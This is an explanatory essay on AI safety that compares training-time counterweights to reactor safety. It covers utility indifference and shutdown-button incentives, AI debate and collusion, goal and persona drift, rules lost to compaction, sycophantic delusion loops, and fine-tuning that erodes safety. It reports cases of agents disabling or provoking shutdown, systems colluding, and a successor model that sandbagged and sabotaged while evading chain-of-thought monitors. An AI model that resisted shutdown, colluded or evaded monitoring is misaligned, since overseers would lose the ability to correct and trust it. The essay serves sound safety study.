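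Diluting bad examples with good ones has the same weakness. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures with up to 90 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent insecure code, the rate was 25 per cent when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code. The net balance therefore depends on the prompt, much as a reactor's depends on its power level, and a test in one state is little guide to behaviour in another.

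Researchers are looking for ways to predict or remove these triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revives more of the behaviour when the model's internal state is closer to the one the inoculation instruction produces. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word that ordinary users would be unlikely to type as the marker. Every tested prompt that contained the word increased misbehaviour, and prompts that replaced it with English synonyms often still brought the behaviour out. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a more direct repair by training the inoculated model to give its normal answers even when the instruction is present.

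### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

The counterweights in this section act only during training, whereas a CANDU reactor's shutdown rods hang above the core for as long as the reactor runs. When training ends, developers stop applying the penalty, the multiplier, the steering and the inoculation instruction. Any remaining protection comes from what the model has learned, and later training can weaken it.

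Developers also have no equivalent of the void coefficient. The closest candidates are the constants α and γ in Gao and colleagues' curve, but the team could fit them only because a gold model scored every answer. A developer who wants human judgments would have to pay people to rate samples throughout training. Even then, the constants would not carry over to another training method. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, so a safe distance for one method may be wrong for the other.

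AI training also differs from safety engineering in that developers often build the compensator from the same data or model as the hazard. If the reward model and the network that scores harmfulness learn from the same people's ratings, both may miss the same kind of polished but false answer. Steering has a similar dependence, because developers extract the trait's direction from the model they want to correct. A nuclear engineer would check such a design for common-cause failures, in which one fault makes several components fail.

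Training makes such shared blind spots more dangerous than they are in a reactor, because an answer that earns a high reward and escapes the penalty becomes more common. A pipe does not become more likely to break when both shutdown systems are out of order. Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 exploits the reward, and that the harmfulness score misses 1 in 100 of those. Only 1 answer in 100,000 gets past both, which would be a reassuring figure for a shutdown system. But if each round of training multiplies the odds of such answers by 1.5, they make up half of all answers after about 28 rounds. Without the harmfulness score, exploits would reach that share in about 17 rounds, so a check that catches 99 per cent of them delays this by about 11 rounds.

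This calculation assumes that the model produces the rare answer often enough for training to reinforce it. The model may never produce it in a short run, which is one reason stopping early can work. Developers can also withhold a set of human ratings from the training of both networks and stop when the model's performance on that set begins to fall. This check is more independent, especially if different people provide the ratings, but it becomes less so each time developers use it to choose between versions of the model.

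## Setting AI systems and incentives against each other

Training penalties oppose a flawed behaviour while a model learns. Another proposal is to add a term to an AI agent's goals so that it has nothing to gain by resisting shutdown, and this term would stay in force after training. A further proposal uses one AI system to find faults in another, so that the check can become more capable along with the system it checks.

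### Utility indifference

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses the action it expects to serve its goal best. An agent that is shut down early usually achieves less of its goal, so it has an incentive to prevent shutdown. Resistance can also be self-reinforcing, because an agent that escapes one correction keeps the goal that made it resist and may use the extra time to become harder to stop.

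In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed cancelling this incentive by compensating the agent for shutting down, a method known as utility indifference. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analysed a version with a shutdown button. The agent takes an action, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent then acts again. Let U_N be the value of the outcome under the agent's normal goal, and U_S its value under a separate goal that rewards shutting down. The agent maximises

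U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f if somebody does,

where f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press].

E is the value the agent expects, given its first action. The first term of f adds the value the agent would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the value it expects from the shutdown goal. The agent therefore expects the same value whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will not sacrifice any value under its normal goal just to change the chance of a press. After someone presses the button, no later action can change f, so the agent pursues U_S and shuts down.

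Suppose an agent expects 100 units of value from finishing its work and none from shutting down, and its programmers have a 30 per cent chance of pressing the shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone or give up 1 unit to disable it. Without compensation for being shut down, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 100, or 70 units, and disabling it is worth 99, so the agent does better by disabling it. If the compensation, f, is 100 units, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 100, or 100 units. Disabling it is still worth 99, so the agent does better by leaving it alone.

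If f is only 95, leaving the button alone is worth 98.5 units and the agent disables it. Setting f too high causes the opposite problem. Suppose the agent could also give up 1 unit to alarm its programmers, raising the chance of a press to 90 per cent. With f at 105, alarming them is worth 103.5 units, against 101.5 for leaving the button alone. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might deliberately cause harm to get its programmers to shut it down.

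The tolerable error depends on how much it costs the agent to interfere:

| Cost of interfering | Agent disables the button if f is below | Agent provokes a press if f is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.7 | 116.7 |
| 1 | 96.7 | 101.7 |
| 0.1 | 99.7 | 100.2 |
| 0.01 | 99.97 | 100.02 |

An agent that became better at deceiving people could interfere with less effort, so an error in f that was once harmless could start to matter. The two effects are large and nearly cancel, so the margin between them is small compared with either one.

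The right compensation also changes with the agent's prospects. If good luck raised the value of finishing the work to 110 while f stayed at 100, leaving the button alone would be worth 107 units and disabling it 109. The formula avoids this incentive to disable the button by recalculating f from the agent's current expectations. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, add that the calculation has to use the agent's own estimates even where these are wrong. The agent's incentive depends on its expectations, unlike a reactor's balance, which depends on actual physical conditions.

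### Objections to indifference

Soares and colleagues identified two problems that remain even when f is exact. The first is that f cancels the agent's incentive to disable the shutdown button but also any incentive to preserve what the button does, including in anything the agent builds. Suppose the agent writes software to control heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey the button would reduce the agent's utility by 0.01 units. The shutdown goal might assign −1,000 to an outcome in which the machinery keeps running after a press, but f would then rise by 1,000 to keep the two outcomes equal. The agent would therefore leave out the stop function to avoid losing the 0.01 units.

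The other problem arises because the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 units to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 units on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and f gives the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

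Armstrong and O'Rourke offered partial repairs. In their example, a robot hands out wristbands to concert-goers who look old enough to drink, and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns 0.99 points per person instead of about 0.50. A correction to its reward when it switches jobs cancels the gain it expects from serving drinks, so it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. But the robot would neither gain nor lose by deleting this correction, so it has no reason to preserve it. They suggested leaving a small fraction of the later reward uncancelled. This deliberately makes the compensation slightly too high, so an agent that could interfere with little enough effort would again have a reason to bring about the switch.

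They also tied rewards to events that the agent cannot influence, such as whether a customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. This removes the reason to manipulate the event. However, they acknowledge that it does not suit cases in which people need real control over the agent, such as a shutdown button. Another version relies on random human checks, which give people some actual influence.

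The details of the compensation matter too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examined a simple version in which the agent receives a reward equal to what it expects at the moment it reaches the button. The agent can still have an incentive to avoid ever reaching the button, or to turn itself into an agent without a button. *Human Control* (2023) set out conditions under which utility indifference makes an agent obey a shutdown instruction. Caution must not reduce the agent's reward, and the agent's indifference must leave people alert and able to shut down any subagents too. These conditions largely assume away the machinery problem, in which caution reduced the reward by 0.01 units.

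Soares and colleagues also objected more generally to countering a bad incentive with an opposing one. If a toaster is going to burn the bread, they wrote, its designers should not add a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. They were criticising explicit penalties for deception and for blocking the shutdown button. Under such penalties, the agent still searches for anything they fail to cover, whereas a reactor does not search for states that its control rods cannot handle. This objection applies only partly to utility indifference, which cancels the incentive instead of punishing particular actions. But the original goal remains, so the cancellation has to stay exact while the agent learns, builds things and changes itself.

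Nobody can yet insert the compensating term f into a language model's goals, because developers do not write those goals down as a formula. They could add the compensation to the reward during training, but the model might learn something other than indifference to the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues presented the button as a toy model for studying incentives, and it is more useful for that than as a design.

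### AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems debate each other. Each answers a question, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system has an incentive to expose the other's errors. During training, a lie that fooled the judge would earn a reward and become more common. The opponent's rebuttal is meant to counteract this.

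The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, but suppose Alice claims there are 80,000. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range, perhaps 42,000 and 38,000. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. She divides that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime, and otherwise only has to add and subtract.

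A judge with limited computing time who checks an answer directly can handle only questions with short, checkable proofs. Irving and colleagues showed that if two AI systems debate the answer and both play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that took. The result assumes perfect play and a judge who follows an algorithm reliably, and real debaters and human judges don't meet those assumptions.

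Irving and colleagues also ran an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image, and the debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits correctly. Its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent when an honest debater faced a liar who had to name a false digit in advance, but only to 74.4 per cent when the liar did not have to commit to one digit. Part of the benefit therefore came from the commitment rule. The debaters also could not lie about the pixels, which made the task easier than a debate in words.

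In a later experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), two language models debated questions about a story that the judge could not read, and could quote from it to support their answers. Language-model judges answered 76 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 48 per cent without a debate, and human judges answered 88 per cent correctly, compared with 60 per cent. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped less consistently on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Hiding the story is an imperfect substitute for giving the debaters superior ability, because a judge can check a quotation much more easily than a chain of reasoning that is too advanced for them to follow.

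Judges may also respond to the wrong things. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, used two plans to write each debater's turn. One fixed the evidence and conclusion and the other controlled the style, so the effect of style can be separated from that of content. If style sways the judge, training will favour whichever style persuades.

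The debaters have to be evenly matched, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Irving and colleagues suggested using the same network for both. Bob's ability to refute lies then grows as fast as Alice's ability to tell them, whereas no shutdown rod grows stronger at the same rate as the hazard it counters. But if the network has a false belief, both debaters share it, and neither will point it out.

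Training can also oscillate. Once both debaters are honest, they may forget how to refute lies, and one can then start lying again and win until the other relearns the skill. The rebuttal would lag, much like the penalty in the simulated robot described earlier. Irving and colleagues suggested training against saved opponents from earlier stages, although this may not work.

### Flaws that nobody can find

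An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. A dishonest debater can cause this by splitting an easy question into subclaims so difficult that neither debater can tell which is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in debate experiments without anyone designing it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater can win with modest computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. Those rules require the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people can check, which gives up much of the saving.

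*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task instead. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim in the same way. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins.

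Suppose that Alice's conclusion needs all 100 of her subclaims to be true, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can assign each subclaim a probability of 0.99. Alice cannot show that any of these figures is unreasonable, because 99 of the 100 subclaims are true. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so Alice's argument fails, as it should.

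Bob can use the same tactic against a correct argument. If all 100 subclaims are true, Alice can prove any one of them, but this shows only that Bob's estimate was 0.01 too low. The method therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't change the conclusion. An argument that needs only 60 of its 100 subclaims to be true would easily hold under Bob's estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a stable argument can always win. They also proved that an honest estimator, using only somewhat more computation than a dishonest prover, can win on average whether or not the prover's argument is stable.

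The protocol thus rejects some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones, which suits a safety device as long as it doesn't reject so many that nobody uses it. It is not yet known how many real questions have stable arguments. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Even with a proof that honest strategies can win, training might not find them.

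### The collusion argument

Debate also assumes that Alice and Bob oppose each other. If both gained more by deceiving the judge together, neither would expose the other. Irving and colleagues therefore kept the game strictly competitive, because a bonus for mutual honesty would have given the debaters a common interest in appearing honest.

Eric Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can make collusion between AI systems unlikely even if the systems are far more intelligent than humans. Collusion gets harder as the systems differ more in abilities, knowledge and roles, because each must rely on others whose behaviour it cannot predict. One defector can be enough to reveal the plan. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts this part of Drexler's report, concludes that developers can readily avoid collusion among question-answering systems and can therefore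 use very capable ones to work on safety.

The argument is stronger when more systems are involved, but only if they decide independently. If 20 systems each had an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping a secret, all 20 would keep it about 12 per cent of the time. If they were copies of one model and always decided alike, they would all keep it 90 per cent of the time.

Critics reply that very capable systems could collude without communicating. If they could all get a better outcome by cooperating than by betraying one another, each might recognise this and predict that the others would too. A reward for exposing a partner would not prevent this if the systems cared more about something outside the game, such as avoiding retraining. This objection is strongest against debate, which has only two players and may use the same network for both. Some people accept Drexler's argument for large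 and varied groups of systems but reject it for debate.

Drexler has yet to prove that developers can create and maintain enough differences between systems, and his critics have yet to prove that systems with different goals and information would find a common plan. There is some evidence that developers cannot simply assume that systems are isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

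### Correlated errors

AI systems can also fail together without colluding if they make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure this by comparing the wrong answers that different models give to multiple-choice questions.

An early study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, and all of them got the same 160 wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers, so if the models had chosen among these at random, about 23 per cent of them would have picked the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did. Some of these may be errors in the answer key, which would make the models' mistakes look more alike than they are.

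*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on larger collections of tests, one of which covered 349 models. Two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and related models did so more often. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Accurate models also made more similar errors than inaccurate ones.

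Better models may provide less additional protection than their scores suggest if they also share more of their errors. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions and share 40 per cent of their errors, so they make the same mistake on 8 per cent of questions. If better models are each wrong on only 10 per cent but share 70 per cent of their errors, they make the same mistake on 7 per cent. Each model's error rate has halved, but shared mistakes have fallen by only an eighth.

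*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, on average 87 per cent of them chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right on more than 99 per cent of questions.

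For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, so the right answer was usually present but outvoted. Debate could do better than voting, since a single debater with a sound argument might persuade the judge. But a model with the right answer would have to be one of the two debaters, and the judge would have to recognise its argument as sound.

Shared errors can also impair the judge if it is a language model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Such a judge could accept a false claim because it would have made the same mistake. Pairing debaters from one company with a judge from another might help, but the case of Google and Writer suggests that models from different companies can still make the same errors.

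### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Developers can combine debate, reward training and other methods in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether such techniques would fail under the same conditions. The CANDU reactor's two shutdown systems raise the same common-cause problem, but AI developers have no test records for estimating how much of the failure risk is shared.

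Dung and Mai examined seven techniques and seven conditions. The table gives their judgements for three of the techniques. In AI feedback, one model scores the answers of another during training. Representation engineering changes a model's internal representation of a trait, as preventative steering does.

| Condition | Could AI feedback fail? | Could debate fail? | Could representation engineering fail? |
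|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay extra for safety | No | Unclear | No |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over | Yes | Yes | Yes |

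Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, has all the weaknesses of AI feedback. Training on human feedback has all of them except collusion. These three methods are the easiest to add to current training, but because they share so many weaknesses, combining them would provide much less protection than combining three methods with different weaknesses. Dung and Mai cite a supporting experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and found that three standard training methods used together did not reliably remove it.

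Debate and representation engineering share the fewest weaknesses among the affordable techniques. Only the last of the seven conditions clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them, and argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable one with common weaknesses. Suppose developers already use a technique that fails 10 per cent of the time. If they add a second that fails equally often and shares 80 per cent of its failures with the first, both will fail together at least 8 per cent of the time. If the second instead fails 30 per cent of the time but independently of the first, both will fail together 3 per cent of the time.

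The table records the reasoned judgement of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. A "yes" may stand for a remote possibility or a likely one. Some entries also depend on unproven assumptions. The judgement that debate escapes the problem of faked good behaviour rests entirely on formal results that honest strategies can win, and those results assume a judge who can follow the debate. Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system that developers had trained by debate, so it is untested whether debate would work alongside representation engineering in such a system.

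## How AI safeguards change with use and retraining

A language model does not wear out with use, because conversations do not change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its safeguards can still weaken, because a long conversation or task can put the model in conditions that its developers never tested. Developers or their customers may also train the model further, or replace it with a more capable one while keeping the old safeguard.

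Conditions within a conversation resemble a reactor's operating state, such as its power level, because they can change back. Retraining is more like wear because its effects last until someone trains the model again, but unlike wear, it is deliberate and happens at a known time. A safeguard may also work exactly as before but no longer be enough for a more capable model.

### Goal drift in long tasks

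On each turn, a language model continues the conversation so far, so the same weights receive a different input each time. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI did not specify how long such conversations were or how often the safeguards failed.

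Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured a related problem in agents called goal drift. They had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio with the main goal of minimising carbon emissions. The agents first had to pursue profit as a means to that goal, then switch back to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). In 240 runs it never bought the wrong stocks, although it sometimes failed to sell all of those it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

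Most of the drift disappeared when the team replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token of the same total length, so length alone did not explain it. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings, drift increased with the number of strings. They concluded that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, goal drift is self-reinforcing, because each action that departs from the goal gives the agent another example to copy.

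Newer models are better than older ones at keeping to an assigned goal when they start a run from the beginning. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put eight models in the same simulation with instructions to maximise profit, and all except GPT-4o mini kept to the goal for 30 steps, despite messages urging them to favour the environment. They then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Over the next 10 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all the variations.

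As with an aircraft's controller, tests with only small disturbances, such as those that start from a clean history, cannot find the point beyond which a model fails to recover. The team also could not predict that point from a simpler test of whether a model follows its operator's instructions when a user contradicts them. Qwen3-235B did better on that test than several models, even though they resisted drift better. For some models, recovery also depended on how the instructions were worded. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when its instructions said explicitly that it had to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held.

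Drift does not always keep growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far the outputs of three open models moved from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference, in conversations of around ten turns or fewer. They fitted the change in this distance D from one turn to the next with

ΔD = a + bD.

If b is negative, the distance settles at −a/b, where the push away from the reference equals the pull back towards it. For Llama 3.1 8B, this distance was an estimated 20.4, and reminding the model of its goal lowered the estimate to 17.6. Reminders therefore offset only part of the drift.

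A negative b is weaker evidence of a restoring effect than it may seem. Fluctuating measurements of a constant distance would also give a negative b, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. The conversations were also much shorter than those in which OpenAI reported trouble.

### Persona drift

A model can also drift away from the helpful character that its developers trained it to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure this drift inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average activations for these roles to the activations for the model's usual assistant character.

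Other AI models then played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. The tested models stayed close to the assistant when the topic was coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The content of the latest message affected where the model's next reply fell on the axis more than the model's previous position did, accounting for between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation. In one conversation, Qwen had taken on the role of a broker of inside information and consistently complied with harmful requests. After a series of practical questions brought it back towards the assistant role, it refused a harmful request in about half of the reruns. This kind of persona drift is reversible, so it is a change in the model's operating state.

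Position on the axis is a rough measure of danger, and its correlation with later harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. However, the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gives more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to limit drift, by a method they call activation capping. If h stands for the activations in one layer of the model, v for the axis and τ for the limit, the method replaces h with

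h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis. Above the limit nothing changes, and below it the formula moves the position up to τ. Unlike preventative steering, the cap works while people use the model.

The team tested the cap on Qwen and Llama with role-playing prompts designed to get around safety training. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability. Such prompts had worked 65 to 89 per cent of the time on the three uncapped models, so a reduction of that size would still leave them working roughly 26 to 35 per cent of the time. The team did not test frontier models or models trained to reason at length, and the users were simulated. Applying the cap requires access to a model's internal activations.

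### Rules lost in a summary

When an agent works long enough to fill the space available for its history, the software that runs it replaces the older part with a short summary, a step called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) used nine tasks and seven models to test whether rules survive compaction. In one task, a rule forbids the agent from emailing anyone outside the company, and a user later asks it to do so.

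With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After the history was compacted into a summary, models did what a rule prohibited in 30 per cent of runs, compared with 47 per cent when there had never been a rule. The rate after compaction ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Violations depended on whether the summary kept the rule. In Chen's original set of five models, violations occurred in none of the runs where the summary kept the rule and in 38 per cent of those where it didn't.

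GLM-5.1 did well because of its summaries. When it worked from summaries written by DeepSeek's model, it broke the rules in 53 per cent of runs. A developer who switched to a cheaper summarising model could therefore remove a safeguard without changing the agent.

Compaction mostly affected rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit. Violations of these rules rose from zero to 50 per cent, while violations of common safety norms, which models also learn in training, rose by only 6 percentage points. A missing rule goes unnoticed during the agent's ordinary work until someone makes a forbidden request, much as a failed standby valve goes unnoticed until the next test.

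When Chen put the rule back after each compaction, using about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero. With only 27 runs per model, however, the true violation rate for any one model could still be as high as about 10 per cent.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that explicitly refused a malicious request but later began to carry it out, often with apparently harmless steps such as inspecting files. The paper attributes this to software that treats a refusal as ordinary text, so the agent keeps planning. A refusal that ended the task until a person restarted it would be equivalent to the Canadian rule against interrupting a reactor's automatic shutdown.

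### Agreeable chatbots and users' beliefs

In a long conversation, the user changes too. A sycophantic chatbot can strengthen a user's false suspicion by agreeing with it, and the user's next message then prompts stronger agreement. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) calls this loop "bidirectional belief amplification".

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this spiraling with a user who reasons perfectly from what she knows. She starts undecided about a claim, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, more often the one she thinks is more likely to be true. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. It replies either impartially, by reporting one of them at random, or sycophantically, by reporting whatever best supports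 the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make that up. She assumes that every reply is impartial.

Each reply changes the odds the user gives the claim by a factor of 1.5. If the chatbot keeps agreeing with the claim, her confidence in it rises from 50 to 60 per cent after one reply, 88 per cent after five and over 99 per cent after twelve. As her confidence grows, she repeats the claim more often, and the chatbot agrees with it more often.

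These settings imply a threshold. Suppose that she is already almost sure of something false, and let π be the share of sycophantic replies. Each of these moves her one step further towards the falsehood, while an impartial reply moves her 0.2 steps back on average. The net balance per round is

π − 0.2(1 − π),

which is positive when π exceeds about 0.17. Above that level, talking to the chatbot makes her error worse on average.

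A chatbot restricted to true evidence can still choose which evidence to mention. At least one of its two items supports the falsehood 64 per cent of the time, so a sycophantic reply moves the user 0.28 steps the wrong way on average, and the threshold rises to about 0.42. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for a range of frontier models, measured in 2025. By that estimate, a rule against false statements weakens the loop but does not reverse it. In their simulations of 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting, truthful chatbots reduced false certainty but did not eliminate it. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly.

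*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) uses a different mathematical approach and also finds a critical threshold beyond which sycophantic feedback amplifies the user's existing beliefs. Both models show that such a loop is possible but don't estimate how often it happens.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined chatbot conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm. They used a language model to classify the 391,562 messages and checked the results against a sample of human judgements. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21 per cent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. About 16 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations.

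Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or long conversations may produce romantic messages, and Moore and colleagues allow for both. Their participants had all reported harm, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary users. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) adds that, without systematic research, nobody knows what condition most people in the reported cases have. That is a good reason to avoid the popular term "AI psychosis", but the feedback loop does not depend on the diagnosis.

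OpenAI has since changed its safeguards for such conversations. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut responses that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65 per cent. It later added short safety summaries that carry warning signs forward, the reverse of what happened to the rules in Chen's experiment. With GPT-5.5 Instant, its measure of safe responses improved by 52 per cent in cases involving harm to others and by 39 per cent in cases involving suicide or self-harm. All these figures are relative changes reported by the company, so an outsider would also need the rate of unsafe responses at each conversation length to know the margin.

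### Further training

Training a model on new data can weaken its safety behaviour even if the data are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. After fine-tuning, the share of answers to harmful requests that received the worst grade for harmfulness rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama 2 7B. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service could therefore weaken its safeguards unintentionally.

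Ji and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for why retraining can weaken safeguards in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They found it easier to train a model back towards its earlier behaviour than away from it. Models that had received more safety training also lost it faster at first when trained on opposing examples. In their theory, a dataset's influence on the model depends on its size, and pre-training uses far more data than safety training. The return to earlier behaviour was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training. The experiments used models much smaller than today's leading ones, so extending that trend to leading models is a guess.

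The restoring effect here is a pull towards pre-training behaviour. It works against safety by undoing what developers added, unlike the pull towards the reference model that kept errors small in the experiments on conversational drift. More safety training of the same kind may therefore give less lasting protection than its immediate results suggest.

How much safety a model loses depends on how developers train it. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this loss to poorly chosen training settings. Better settings reduced Llama models' unsafe answers from 16 to about 5 per cent without making the models less useful. Averaging the weights over the course of training, which prevents sudden changes, also preserved safety.

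Another approach limits how far fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects these tokens, where a model either begins a refusal or doesn't. When they restricted changes to them, the model kept more of its safety behaviour after fine-tuning. The restriction resembles a KL penalty concentrated where drift does most harm.

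Developers may misjudge how well such methods work if they test only once, because a good score may be due to luck. Fraser and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that safety scores showed surprising variation even after trivial changes to the fine-tuning procedure.

Fine-tuning and compaction threaten different safeguards. In Chen's experiment, compaction removed rules written into the conversation, but the norms that models had learned in training mostly survived. Fine-tuning erodes those learned norms. A rule that the software repeats in every conversation remains after fine-tuning, although the retrained model may follow it less reliably.

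### A more capable successor

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers use other models to check this text, known as the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the text reveals what the model is doing, and whether it does can change when a new model replaces an old one.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning in seemingly unrelated text.

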